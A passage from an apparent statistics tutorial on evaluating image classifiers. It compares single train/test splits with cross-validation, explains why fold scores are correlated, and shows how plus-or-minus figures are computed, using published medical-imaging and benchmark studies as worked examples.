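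Basha and colleagues also used the 1,638 held-out images to choose the design of each network's final layers, which probably raised their scores a little. They then ranked their best result, 98.8% from a network called VGG-16, above the 79.4% to 97.1% reported in five earlier papers, without saying how those papers had split the data. A reader can't tell from such a ranking whether the method is better or was trained on more flower images.

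The versions also weight the classes differently. Under the official split, the largest class has 238 test images and the smallest has 20, so the largest counts nearly 12 times as much toward overall accuracy. If the test set in the Hugging Face version is one of the two small official sets, as its size suggests, it has ten images per class. A network that is more accurate on the larger classes will then score higher on the official test set, even if its accuracy on each class is the same in both sets.

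Even the original results are not directly comparable with later ones. According to a copy of the dataset's notes at the University of Waikato, the 2008 paper that introduced the dataset used 103 categories, two of which were later merged because both were petunias.

### Test images of a different kind, and unstratified folds

Some official test sets come from a different place or time than the training images. A hospital might supply training scans from one machine and test scans from its replacement. Cross-validation on the training scans then measures accuracy only on the old machine, and will usually give a higher figure than the official test set. Using more folds won't close this gap. A researcher can check for this kind of difference by pooling all the scans and drawing many random splits of the same sizes as the official one. If accuracy on the official split is well below accuracy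 on nearly all the random splits, the official test images are probably different in kind, or at least harder.

Random splitting without stratification can also lower the average, because a class that is overrepresented in the test set is underrepresented in the training set. Kohavi illustrates this with the Iris dataset, which has 50 flowers from each of three species, and a classifier that always predicts the most common species in its training set. Its true accuracy is 33.3%, but it averaged 21.7% over 500 random splits with two thirds of the flowers for training, because the most common species in the training set was always the least common in the test set. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives 0%. Removing one flower leaves 49 of its species and 50 of each of the others, so the classifier never predicts the right species.

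The effect is much smaller for real classifiers, but it occurs with rare classes in the same way. Suppose ten of the 1,000 images in the running example show a rare class. With stratified 5-fold cross-validation, a network tested on one of these images has trained on eight of the others. Without stratification, it has trained on 7.2 of them on average, because the folds with the most rare images to test leave the fewest for training. Having fewer training images lowers accuracy on that class if its learning curve is steep.

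### Averaging fold scores or pooling predictions

After k rounds, the researcher can average the k fold scores or compute one score from all the predictions. If the folds are equal in size, both calculations give the same accuracy, as with the 90.2% in the running example.

Pooling the predictions and averaging the fold scores can give different balanced accuracies if the folds hold different numbers of images from a rare class. Suppose again that there are ten rare images, and that the folds contain 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 of them, of which the networks classify 4, 3, 0, 0 and 1 correctly. Pooling gives 8 out of 10, or 80%. Averaging the five folds gives (100 + 100 + 0 + 0 + 100)/5, or 60%, because a fold with one rare image counts as much as a fold with four. If accuracy on the other class is 90% in every fold, balanced accuracy is 85% with pooling and 75% with averaging. Stratified folds would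 each have two rare images, and the two calculations would agree. If a fold has no rare images, it has no score for that class, so the average over all five folds is undefined.

The AUC depends on comparing positive cases with negative ones, and even with perfect stratification, the average AUC across folds can differ from the AUC of the pooled predictions. Averaging uses only comparisons between cases that the same network scored, while pooling adds comparisons between scores from different networks, which may not use the same scale. Suppose the network for the first fold gives a positive case 0.4 and a negative case 0.2, while the network for the second gives a positive case 0.9 and a negative case 0.6. Each network ranks its own cases perfectly, so the average AUC is 1. In the pooled data, the first positive case scores below the second negative one, so only three of the four positive-negative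 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.

The average of the per-fold AUCs is more relevant to a researcher who will use a single network, because that network's scores will never be ranked against another's. Leave-one-out cross-validation requires pooling the scores from all folds, because each fold is a single image and AUC can't be computed from one image.

### 100% and 99.26% on the same lung scans

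Dadhirao, Kamireddy and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic benchmarking of deep transfer learning architectures and optimization strategies*, scored the same type of network with both methods. They trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in lung ultrasound, starting with 681 still frames from video clips, 455 of them from COVID-19 patients. Rotated, shifted and stretched copies brought the total to 4,767 images.

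With a fixed 80/20 split, the network DenseNet-121, trained with the Adam optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training), classified all 954 test images correctly. It was the best of 91 combinations of 13 pretrained networks and seven optimizers. Stratified 5-fold cross-validation, run afterward on this combination alone, gave accuracies of 99.18%, 99.34%, 99.11%, 99.42% and 99.27%, with a mean of 99.26%.

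Training size can't explain the 0.74-point gap, because both methods train on 80% of the images. The fixed split's 100% was the highest of 91 scores on the same 954 test images, and eight other combinations missed only one image. Picking the top score when results are this close favours a combination that was lucky on those images, and the luck doesn't carry over to new folds. Dadhirao and colleagues call the fixed split "favorable but representative", but they use its 100% in their table of earlier methods, the best of which scored 99.11%. Cross-validating the eight other combinations would have shown whether DenseNet-121 was more accurate than them.

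If errors were independent, a network with an error rate of 0.74% would make about seven errors on 954 images and would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of making none. But each original frame has seven images, and a network that recognises a frame will probably recognise most of its copies. The 954 images therefore amount to far fewer independent tests, which makes a perfect score much less surprising.

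The cross-validated accuracy also has problems. It is 99.11% ± 0.35% in the paper's abstract but 99.26% ± 0.13% in the results section. If the folds contained 953 or 954 images, four of the five fold accuracies don't match any whole number of errors. For example, six errors would give 99.37% and seven would give 99.27%, so no whole number of errors gives the reported 99.34%. Dadhirao and colleagues may have averaged accuracy over batches of images, or used folds of a different size.

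Both figures may also be too high. Dadhirao and colleagues acknowledge that near-identical images could be in both the training and the test set, since they did not check that each patient's frames stayed together. The 226 frames without COVID-19 became 1,582 images, exactly seven per frame, but 1,265 went into training and 317 into testing. Neither number is a multiple of seven, so at least one frame must have had copies in both sets. If the folds were drawn from the same pool of copies, cross-validation would have the same problem, and the close agreement between the two figures would not be evidence against it.

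## How much averaging over folds steadies the figure

Averaging accuracy over several splits gives a steadier figure than using one, because easy and hard test sets partly cancel out. If the splits were independent, averaging five of them would cut the variance to a fifth. But every split divides the same images, so their scores tend to err in the same direction, and at some point extra splits stop helping.

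### The variance of an average

Suppose a researcher draws K random splits and averages the K accuracies. Write σ² for the variance of a single accuracy and τ for the covariance between two of them, which is positive if they tend to be too high or too low together. The variance of the sum is made up of K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of splits. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

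Var(average) = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

As K grows, the first term shrinks to zero and the second approaches τ. Even thousands of splits can't bring the variance below τ.

The covariance comes from the images that the splits have in common. An image that most networks misclassify lowers the score on every split that tests it. The training sets overlap too, so if the 1,000 images in the running example are unusually instructive, all the networks will score higher than average. More splits can't remove either effect, because both depend on which 1,000 images the researcher collected, so the researcher would need new images.

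A researcher with one dataset can't measure τ directly, which is also why it is hard to build a reliable error bar from fold scores. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a rough value. They pretend that whether a network classifies an image correctly depends only on the image, and not on which other images the network was trained on. Two scores are then correlated only through the images that both splits test. In the running example, each test set holds 200 of the 1,000 images, so two random test sets share 40 images on average, a fifth of each. The correlation is therefore 0.2. In general it equals the test fraction t, so τ = tσ² and the formula becomes:

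Var(average) = σ²(t + (1 − t)/K)

For the running example, the standard error from test-set noise falls as follows.

| Random 80/20 splits | Variance left, compared with one split | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.12 points |
| 2 | 60% | 1.64 points |
| 5 | 36% | 1.27 points |
| 10 | 28% | 1.12 points |
| 20 | 24% | 1.04 points |
| 100 | 21% | 0.97 points |
| No limit | 20% | 0.95 points |

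The first five splits bring most of the improvement. The last row is also the standard error for a single test set of 1,000 images. If all networks make the same mistakes, averaging can do no better than testing on every image in the dataset.

One round of 5-fold cross-validation reaches that level with only five networks. Its test folds don't overlap, so under the same assumption their scores are uncorrelated, and the standard error is 0.95 points, compared with 1.27 for five random splits. The random splits do worse because they test some images repeatedly and others not at all.

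Nadeau and Bengio call their value a "very naive surrogate" for the true correlation. They expected it to work for models that barely change when the training data change, such as simple models with few parameters, but not for decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, which can change a great deal. Networks fine-tuned on a few hundred images can also differ a lot from one another, so the table may be quite inaccurate for them.

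### Reshuffling the same 681 patients

In *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability of machine learning* (2021), Singh, Pencina and colleagues compared single splits with cross-validation. Using records of 681 patients who had undergone a heart scan, they trained four kinds of model to predict which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The models used 30 clinical and imaging measurements per patient, not the scans themselves, and the scores are AUCs rather than accuracies.

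Each evaluation was repeated with 100 random seeds, each producing a different stratified split of the patients. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC.

| Model | 70/30 split | 50/50 split | 10-fold | 10-fold, repeated 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.687–0.850 | 0.721–0.815 | 0.750–0.771 | 0.760–0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.726–0.853 | 0.739–0.833 | 0.783–0.802 | 0.791–0.797 |
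| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.698–0.850 | 0.734–0.821 | 0.781–0.801 | 0.789–0.794 |
| Random forest | 0.753–0.854 | 0.759–0.841 | 0.789–0.810 | 0.797–0.802 |

For naive Bayes, the best and worst seeds differed by 0.163 with a 70/30 split and by 0.021 with 10-fold cross-validation. With a 70/30 split, one team could have reported 0.850 for naive Bayes while another reported 0.753 for a random forest, even though the random forest's worst 10-fold result was better than the best one for naive Bayes. Results varied less with 50/50 splits than with 70/30 splits, as one would expect from the larger test sets.

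The extra computing time was small for models of this kind. A random forest took 1.6 seconds with a 70/30 split, 3.8 seconds with 10-fold cross-validation and 26 seconds with ten repeats. Fine-tuning a neural network a hundred times takes far longer.

A second dataset of 2,691 patients gave similar results. The AUC from a single 70/30 split still varied by 0.07 to 0.09 depending on the seed, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 in the smaller dataset.

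These ranges make cross-validation look more precise than it is, because all 100 seeds reshuffled the same patients. If these 681 patients happened to be easier to classify than most, the 10-fold results would all be too high but would still agree with one another. Reshuffling shows only the part of the formula's variance that shrinks with K, not the floor that remains however large K is.

The confidence intervals in the same study give some idea of the uncertainty that the range over seeds doesn't show. For the highest 10-fold result with naive Bayes, the 95% interval runs from 0.735 to 0.806, more than three times as wide as the range over 100 seeds. The interval for the highest result with ten repeats is much narrower, from 0.756 to 0.778, but Singh and colleagues calculated it by pooling ten predictions for each of the 681 patients. Treating these as predictions for 6,810 different patients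 narrows an interval by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which accounts for all of the apparent improvement.

### A fresh dataset for every run

To measure the floor, a researcher has to repeat the whole evaluation on many separate small datasets and know the true accuracy of every network. Eve and colleagues did this by cutting small datasets out of a very large one.

PatchCamelyon contains 327,680 small images from microscope scans of lymph nodes, and the task is to tell whether the centre of an image shows cancer that has spread to the node. Eve and colleagues used 294,912 of these images. They set aside 244,912 as a benchmarking set, large enough that a network's accuracy on it is practically its true accuracy. From the other 50,000 they drew study sets of 30 to 1,000 images, each to represent a researcher's whole dataset.

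The researchers randomly split each study set 20 times into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. On each split they fine-tuned pretrained networks for 30 passes through the training images and kept the version that scored best on the validation images. They repeated the whole procedure with 50 different study sets.

Three of the four networks, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101_2, were convolutional, the standard design for images for most of the 2010s. The fourth, ViT-B/16, was a transformer, a newer design that needed different training settings from those used here. It learned little, with a true accuracy of 51% to 59%, while the convolutional networks reached 60% to 85% depending on the size of the study set. Eve and colleagues kept it as an example of a method that often fails to learn.

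For each network, they subtracted its accuracy on the benchmarking set from its accuracy on the test images, which leaves only the error from the limited test set. They averaged this error over K splits and calculated the variance of the average across the 50 study sets. They report the results as a sample gain, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally small variance. With 100 test images per split, a gain of 5 means the average is as steady as one network's score on 500 test images.

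If Nadeau and Bengio's approximation were exact, the gain would be K/(1 + (K − 1)t). With a test fraction t of 0.2, the gain could not exceed 5. The measured gains for study sets of 500 images were larger.

| Splits | Approximation | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 | WideResNet101_2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 11.1 | 8.6 |

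The convolutional networks had a true accuracy of about 80% here, so the standard error on a single test set of 100 images is 4 points. Based on the gains in the table, averaging over 20 splits reduces it to between 1.2 and 1.5 points. The approximation would give 2 points.

With only fifty study sets, the variance estimates are imprecise. After 20 splits, the 95% interval for the gain is 7.9 to 16.7 for WideResNet101_2 and 5.7 to 11.9 for DenseNet121, so it's unclear from the table which network gains most. In simulations, Eve and colleagues found that such intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time, and that the estimates tend to be 3% to 14% too high. Two of the gains after five splits exceed 5, the gain that five independent test sets would provide, probably because of noise. Still, all four intervals after 20 splits lie above the 4.2 that the approximation predicts.

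The gains were similar for text. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to predict the star rating of a review, and the gains after 20 splits were 6.1 to 11.1. In every experiment the gain was still rising after five splits. Many researchers stop there because 5-fold cross-validation has then tested every image once.

Even with a large gain, the accuracy estimate from a tiny dataset is imprecise. With study sets of 30 images, each test set had only six, and the gains after 20 splits were at least 8. A gain of 10 would make the average as precise as a single test on 60 images, and at an accuracy of 60% the standard error would still be about 6 points.

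The gain also reflects only a reduction in test-set noise, because subtracting each network's true accuracy removes the variation from training. All the networks trained on one study set share part of that training variation, and averaging over splits can't reduce the shared part. It seems to have been modest for the 500-image study sets, where the difference in true accuracy between two convolutional networks, averaged over 20 splits, had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points across study sets. That may be an underestimate, since an unusually good study set could help both networks equally without changing the difference.

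Eve and colleagues name other limits. The method needs hundreds of thousands of labelled images and a lot of computing, so they tested only two kinds of real data. They also did not study systematically wrong labels, such as those a simple rule or a non-expert might assign. With such labels, the scores measure agreement with the faulty labels, and averaging over more splits makes the scores steadier without correcting the error.

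### Random splits and repeated 5-fold cross-validation

The approximation suggests that 5-fold cross-validation should beat five random splits but lose its advantage as the number of splits grows. Eve and colleagues compared the two on study sets of 300 images, reshuffling the images and repeating 5-fold cross-validation to get 10 and 20 splits.

| Network | 5 random splits | One round of 5-fold | 20 random splits | Four rounds of 5-fold |
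|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 3.5 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| WideResNet101_2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 8.5 |

As expected, one round of 5-fold cross-validation gave the larger gain for all three networks. DenseNet121's gain of 6.3 is partly luck, because the first split of its 5-fold runs already showed a gain of 1.3, when 1 would be normal. After 20 splits, the differences between the two methods were well within the margin of error. 5-fold cross-validation is therefore the better choice for a researcher who can train only five networks, but either method is suitable with 20.

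### Why the gains exceed the approximation

Under this approximation, each image is either easy for every network or hard for every network. If networks are 80% accurate, for example, they all classify the same 80% of images correctly. Testing a second network on an image then adds no information, and the measured accuracy depends only on how many hard images the dataset happens to contain.

At the other extreme, every network has an 80% chance of classifying each image correctly, independently of the other networks. Testing ten networks on one image is then as good as testing one network on ten images, and the choice of images makes no difference. Real networks are somewhere in between, as the borderline images in Jordan's experiment showed.

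Eve and colleagues account for this by multiplying the test fraction by ρ, the correlation between two networks' results on an image that neither was trained on. The predicted gain becomes:

gain ≈ K/(1 + (K − 1)tρ)

If ρ is 1, the formula is Nadeau and Bengio's approximation. On PatchCamelyon, tρ was between 0.03 and 0.10 for accuracy, so ρ was between about 0.14 and 0.48. The networks often misclassified different images, so testing an image again with a new network added some information. With a ρ of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 9.3 after 20 splits and a ceiling of 16.7, compared with a ceiling of 5 when ρ is 1.

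The pattern is the same in the simulated data, where the task was to predict a number and Eve and colleagues went up to 200 splits with 1,000 training cases. The approximation predicts a gain of 4.9. The gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, a version of linear regression that hardly changes from one training set to another, and 4.9 for ExtraTrees, which averages 200 decision trees. Nadeau and Bengio's worry about trees therefore does not seem to apply when a method averages enough of them. The gain was 9.9 for a small neural network and 14.8 for a method that predicts from 50 randomly chosen features.

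Tuning the settings separately for each split can raise the gain further. With a grid of 12 options for the small neural network, this raised the gain after 20 splits from 6.8 to 14.2, because networks with different settings make different mistakes. The gain for ExtraTrees barely changed, since the search selected nearly the same settings every time.

With very little data, the measured gains are smaller than the formula predicts. In the simulated task with 5 to 10 training cases, 20 splits gave gains of only 2.2 to 4.0. The formula ignores that a case tested in one split helps train the models in others. With so few cases, each one strongly influences the models trained on it, so the errors of different splits are correlated.

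### New seeds and stratified splits

Retraining with several seeds on one split takes as much compute as using several splits. Eve and colleagues compared the two on the simulated task with 100 training cases. They trained each method 20 times on one fixed split and 20 times on redrawn splits.

| Method | Gain, frozen split | Gain, redrawn splits |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| ExtraTrees | 1.0 | 3.8 |
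| Small neural network | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Random features | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Ridge regression has no random element, so retraining it 20 times on the same split gives the same model each time. For the small neural network, about 55% of the variance from the test set came from which cases each run got wrong, and averaging over seeds can remove that part. The other 45% came from which cases were in the test set. Averaging over seeds can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, and five seeds already reduced it by a factor of 1.9. Averaging over new splits reduces both parts.

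For the same number of training runs, drawing a new split each time gave a standard deviation 1.7 to 2 times smaller than retraining on a fixed split. Eve and colleagues made this comparison only on simulated data, but Jordan's CIFAR-10 results suggest the same, since retraining with even 60,000 seeds on a fixed split would have reduced the standard deviation by a factor of less than 2.

Stratification made no detectable difference for the three convolutional networks. PatchCamelyon has as many images with cancer as without, and if a network's error rate is about the same in both classes, its accuracy hardly changes when the test set has a few more images of one class.

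Stratification had a large effect on ViT-B/16, because the model often gave nearly the same output for every image. A network that always predicts "cancer" scores 55% if 55 of the 100 test images show cancer, and 45% if 45 do. Stratification fixes the number of cancer images in the test set, and it halved the variance of ViT-B/16's accuracy on a single split. For two measures that score the predicted probabilities instead of the final predictions, it cut the variance by a factor of 35 to 48. Eve and colleagues recommend stratifying every classification task, since it has no downside, but they found that repeated splitting still helps after stratification.

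### When to stop adding splits

The gain from more splits depends on how often different networks make the same mistakes, so a researcher can estimate after a few splits whether more would help. Eve and colleagues estimate the tρ in the formula above with a statistic they call the redundancy. For each pair of splits, the researcher calculates the correlation between the two networks' results on the images that both splits tested. The redundancy is the average of these correlations, multiplied by the test fraction.

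In the running example, two test sets share about 40 images, and a network with 90% accuracy misclassifies about four of them. Suppose the two networks have two of these errors in common. Both are then wrong on 5% of the shared images, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The correlation is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44, and the redundancy is 0.2 × 0.44, or 0.09. The formula predicts a gain of 7.4 after 20 splits and a standard error of about 0.8 points. If both networks misclassified the same four images, the redundancy would be 0.2 and the predicted gain only 4.2.

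Forty images are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, because one more shared error would raise it from 0.44 to 0.72. Eve and colleagues therefore suggest waiting for three splits, which provide three pairs, or five, which make the estimate about a third less noisy.

They tested this on 243 simulated combinations of task, method and dataset size, chosen in advance. They calculated redundancy from the first three splits of each run, then continued to 200 splits to find the actual gain. None of the runs in the top third for redundancy came from a combination whose gain reached 8 after 20 splits. In the bottom third, about 34% came from combinations whose gain reached at least 7. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop, but low redundancy means only that more splits may be worth running.

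On PatchCamelyon, redundancy also predicted the gain well, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would mean that the order was exactly reversed). But that figure uses redundancies averaged over 50 study sets, and a researcher has only one. The check on single runs used only simulated data.

The method requires random splits, because the test folds in one round of k-fold cross-validation have no images in common. It doesn't work for AUC, which is calculated from pairs of images and so doesn't give each image its own score. It becomes unreliable if the test sets have fewer than four or five images, although in the simulations more splits were always worthwhile at that size.

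### Ranking three networks

A steadier average should also make it easier to tell which network is better. Eve and colleagues ranked the three convolutional networks by their accuracy on the benchmarking set, averaged over all study sets and splits. They then counted how often the results from a single study set put a pair of networks in the same order. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

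| Images in study set | DenseNet121 over WideResNet101_2: gap | Correct with 1 split | Correct with 20 splits | DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2: gap | Correct with 1 split | Correct with 20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.4 | 44% | 74% | 2.6 | 38% | 56% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 70% | 100% | 0.8 | 56% | 60% |
| 300 | 2.5 | 62% | 96% | 0.9 | 46% | 82% |
| 500 | 3.6 | 72% | 100% | 0.3 | 46% | 70% |
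| 800 | 4.0 | 76% | 100% | 0.1 | 46% | 54% |

Ties count as wrong, so a single split can rank two models correctly less than half the time, especially with small test sets, where ties are common. Even with 800 images and a true gap of 4 points, a researcher using one split would have failed to rank DenseNet121 above WideResNet101_2 about a quarter of the time. With 20 splits, the order was right in every run.

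DenseNet121 was more accurate than MobileNetV2 with 30 or 100 training images and less accurate with 300 or 500. With 800, the difference was too small to be sure which was better. Using more splits helps find the better network for the training size used, but it doesn't show which would be better with more images.

Averaging can also change which network ranks first. With 3,000 training reviews, the language model BERT was 0.6 points more accurate on average than XLM-RoBERTa, but it ranked first in only 24% of runs with a single split, compared with 56% of runs with 20 splits. XLM-RoBERTa usually did slightly better, but its training sometimes failed badly, which lowered its average. A researcher who would notice a failed run and train again may reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

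Ranking the networks correctly is easier than showing that the differences between them aren't due to chance. On the 800-image study sets, with 20 splits, WideResNet101_2 came last every time, but a significance test on the scores from one study set detected its gap to each of the other two networks in only about 30% of runs.

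## Reading the plus-or-minus figure across folds

Researchers who use cross-validation usually report a plus-or-minus figure after the average accuracy, as in 90.2% ± 1.5%. This figure may be the spread of the fold scores, the standard error of the average, or half the width of a confidence interval. For the same fold scores, the largest of the three can be nearly three times the smallest.

### Three quantities behind one sign

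The fold spread is the standard deviation of the accuracies on the k folds. In the running example, the accuracies of 89.5%, 92%, 88%, 91% and 90.5% differ from their average by −0.7, 1.8, −2.2, 0.8 and 0.3 points. The squares of these differences add up to 9.3. Dividing that sum by k − 1, which is 4, and taking the square root gives a fold spread of 1.5 points. Some programs divide by k instead, which gives 1.4.

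The standard error of the average is the typical distance between the average and its mean over many datasets. If the five scores were independent, the standard error would be the fold spread divided by √5, or 0.7 points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true accuracy for 95% of datasets. The percentage of datasets for which the method actually does so is its coverage. The usual method multiplies the standard error by a value from the t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only a few scores. This value is 2.78 for five folds and 2.26 for ten.

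| Figure after the ± sign | Calculation | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fold spread | Standard deviation of the five accuracies | 1.5 points |
| Standard error, if folds were independent | 1.5/√5 | 0.7 points |
| 95% interval, if folds were independent | 2.78 × 0.7 | 1.9 points |

Using 1.96 instead of the t value gives an interval of ± 1.3 points, which is too narrow for five scores even if they are independent.

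Test-set noise makes accuracy vary more between folds when there are more folds, but it adds the same standard error to the average. With 1,000 images and an accuracy of 90%, this noise alone gives a typical standard deviation across folds of 2.1 points for five folds and 3.0 points for ten, because each fold has 100 test images instead of 200. The standard error from this noise is 0.95 points in both cases. A larger standard deviation across folds in a paper that used ten folds therefore doesn't show that its average is less reliable.

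### The spread as a guide to other single splits

Each fold score is itself a single-split result, so the spread across folds shows roughly how much a published single-split accuracy could have changed with a different split. With a spread of 1.5 points, two researchers who tested the same method on their own random splits would get results 1.7 points apart on average, and more than 4 points apart about one time in 20.

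The spread across folds applies to test sets of the same size as the folds. A benchmark that tests on 20% of the images has twice as many test images as one fold in ten-fold cross-validation, so its test-set noise is smaller by a factor of about 1.4. The spread is also a poor guide to the gap between two methods tested on the same split, because an easy test set raises both scores.

A spread calculated from a few folds is imprecise. If the fold scores were independent and normally distributed, a measured spread of 1.5 points from five folds would be compatible with a true spread of 0.9 to 4.4 points. With ten folds, the range would narrow to about 1 to 2.7 points.

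The spread across folds also does not reflect anything that shifts all the scores together, such as an unusually easy dataset. If σ² is the variance of a single fold's score and τ is the covariance between two folds' scores, the squared spread is σ² − τ on average.

### Ten folds of bladder scans

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SMMF*, trained a network to tell high-grade from low-grade bladder cancer on MRI scans of 138 patients. They turned 316 slices (single cross-sections through a scan) into 1,760 images by flipping and shearing them and changing their brightness. The network correctly classified 94.9% of the images in a fixed test set.

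The network's stability was checked with 10-fold cross-validation, using eight folds for training, one for validation and one for testing each time. The ten accuracies ranged from 92.0% to 96.0%, with an average of 93.75%. A tenth of the 1,760 images is 176, and allowing for rounding in the last digit, the accuracies correspond to 168, 165, 163, 166, 164, 163, 165, 165, 169 and 162 correct answers out of 176.

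Tao and colleagues report the variance of the accuracies as 0.0001 and conclude that the model has "better stability and generalization". The variance looks small because it is in squared units, with accuracy written as a fraction of 1. The unrounded value is 0.00014 when dividing by ten, or 0.00016 when dividing by nine. The second value gives a standard deviation across folds of 0.0126, which is about 1.3 percentage points, or 2.2 images.

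Even a spread as low as 1.3 points is weak evidence about the network. With 176 independent test images in each fold and a true accuracy of 93.75%, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Ten folds with that much noise would have a spread of 1.3 points or less about one time in ten, so the low value could easily be luck. Any network with this accuracy would show a similar spread on folds of this size.

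The spread is more useful for judging the single-split results in the same paper. On the fixed test set, the new way of combining two kinds of scan classified 167 images correctly (94.9%), three more than the best alternative (93.2%). The same network's score varied by up to seven images between folds.

If the ten scores were independent, the standard error of the average would be 1.26/√10, or 0.4 points, and the 95% interval would be ± 0.9 points. That interval is probably too narrow, partly because the images are not independent. The 1,760 images include an average of between five and six versions of each slice, and most patients contributed several slices.

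Tao and colleagues do not state whether they kept each patient's images in one fold, but the low spread suggests that they did not. If they had, each fold would contain about 32 distinct slices. If the network also got all versions of a slice right or all of them wrong, the expected spread would be about 4.3 points, and the chance of a spread of 1.3 would be less than one in a thousand. This is only a hint, because in practice the network may misclassify some versions of a slice and not others.

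The fixed split is also hard to check. The paper lists 14 patients in the validation set and 14 in the test set, and each set has 19 high-grade and 12 low-grade slices. Patients contributed different numbers of slices, so these matching counts would be a coincidence unless the researchers divided the slices instead of the patients or balanced the two sets.

Counting patients instead of images makes the result much less certain. If the network got all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the dataset would amount to 138 independent tests. The standard error would then be 2.1 points and the 95% interval about ± 4 points. The true uncertainty probably lies between this and the figure for independent images.

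### Why fold scores are not independent

Fold scores remain related even if every image comes from a different patient, because the training sets overlap. The images in fold one also help train the networks that are tested on the other four folds. A mislabelled image in fold one can lower the score on that fold and make the other networks slightly worse.

As with random splits, the variance of the average over k folds is σ²/k + τ(k − 1)/k. The usual estimate divides the sample variance of the fold accuracies by k, which on average gives (σ² − τ)/k. This differs from the true variance by τ, whatever the number of folds, so the usual standard error is too small when τ is positive, as it usually is.

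Correlations too weak to see by looking at the results can still substantially increase the variance of the average. A cross-validation run on 1,000 images produces 1,000 results, each right or wrong, and nearly half a million pairs of results. If every pair had a correlation of only 0.001, the variance of the average would double compared with uncorrelated results.

Bates and colleagues simulated a setting in which the effect is large. Each of the 90 cases had 1,000 measurements, only four of which were related to the class, and the model was a logistic regression with a penalty that removes most measurements. They calculated 90% intervals by treating the individual results as independent, which for accuracy amounts to using the binomial formula on all 90 cases. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31%. The true variance was about 2.65 times the estimate,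 so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

### No unbiased estimate from one run

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no method of estimating the missing covariance from the data is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

Let μ be the expected error rate and ē the rate measured in one run. On average, ē² equals μ² plus the variance of ē, so a researcher could estimate the variance by subtracting an unbiased estimate of μ² from ē². The product of two independent results would be such an estimate, because it averages μ². But cross-validation never produces two results that are certain to be independent, so their product may be a biased estimate of μ².

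The algebra involves three unknown quantities besides μ. Each result is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Let a₁ be the variance of one result, a₂ the covariance between two results in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two results in different folds. With n images and m images per fold, the variance of the measured error rate is:

Var(ē) = a₁/n + a₂(m − 1)/n + a₃(n − m)/n

In the running example, the weights on a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0.001, 0.199 and 0.8. We can compute three averages from the data. In expectation, the average square of a result is μ² + a₁, the average product of two results in the same fold is μ² + a₂, and the average product of two results in different folds is μ² + a₃.

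Weighting the three averages as in the formula gives the right mixture of a₁, a₂ and a₃, but the weights add up to 1, so the result also includes μ². Weights that remove μ² must add up to 0, which makes the mixture wrong. Three averages are too few to separate the four unknowns, a₁, a₂, a₃ and μ.

The theorem rules out only an estimator that is unbiased for all distributions, so an estimator can still have a small bias in practice. It also covers only a single run of cross-validation. Researchers can avoid this limitation by making an assumption about the covariance or by training and testing more times on parts of the data.

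### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

Nadeau and Bengio made an assumption, the approximation τ = tσ², where t is the test fraction. The squared fold spread then averages σ²(1 − t), while the variance of an average over K splits is σ²(t + (1 − t)/K). Dividing the second by the first shows how to turn the squared spread s² into an estimate of the variance:

standard error² = (1/K + n_test/n_train) × s²

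Here n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training images in each split, and n_test/n_train equals t/(1 − t). The usual formula has only the 1/K term. The added term, n_test/n_train, does not shrink as K grows.

In the running example, the factor is 1/5 + 200/800, or 0.45. The standard error becomes 1.5 × √0.45, or 1.0 points, and the 95% interval widens from ± 1.9 to ± 2.8 points. For the bladder scans, the factor is 1/10 + 1/9 if the validation fold counts as training data, and 1/10 + 1/8 if it does not. Either way, the interval widens from ± 0.9 to ± 1.3 points, but it still doesn't account for the repeated slices and patients.

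The corrected interval for the bladder scans is 1.3 points, the same as the fold spread. The two are about equal for almost any 10-fold result, because the interval is the fold spread multiplied by 2.26 × √(1/10 + 1/9), which is 1.04. If "93.8% ± 1.3%" appears in a paper without explanation, the 1.3% could be either one.

The correction is a rule of thumb, especially for k-fold cross-validation. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for random splits, whose test sets overlap. The test folds in k-fold cross-validation do not overlap, so the extra term is only a proxy for other sources of correlation between fold scores. Bates and colleagues object that corrections of this kind do not measure the covariance that causes the problem.

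### The nested scheme of Bates and colleagues

Bates and colleagues avoid the assumption by checking cross-validation estimates against held-out images. They call the method nested cross-validation, a name many researchers also use for a way of tuning settings. Their method measures how far a cross-validation estimate tends to be from the true accuracy, whether or not the researcher tunes anything.

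With five folds, the researcher sets one aside and runs cross-validation on the other four, then trains a model on all four and tests it on the fold set aside. The squared difference between the two accuracies includes both the error of the cross-validation estimate and the noise from testing on a single fold. The size of that noise is known, so the researcher can subtract it.

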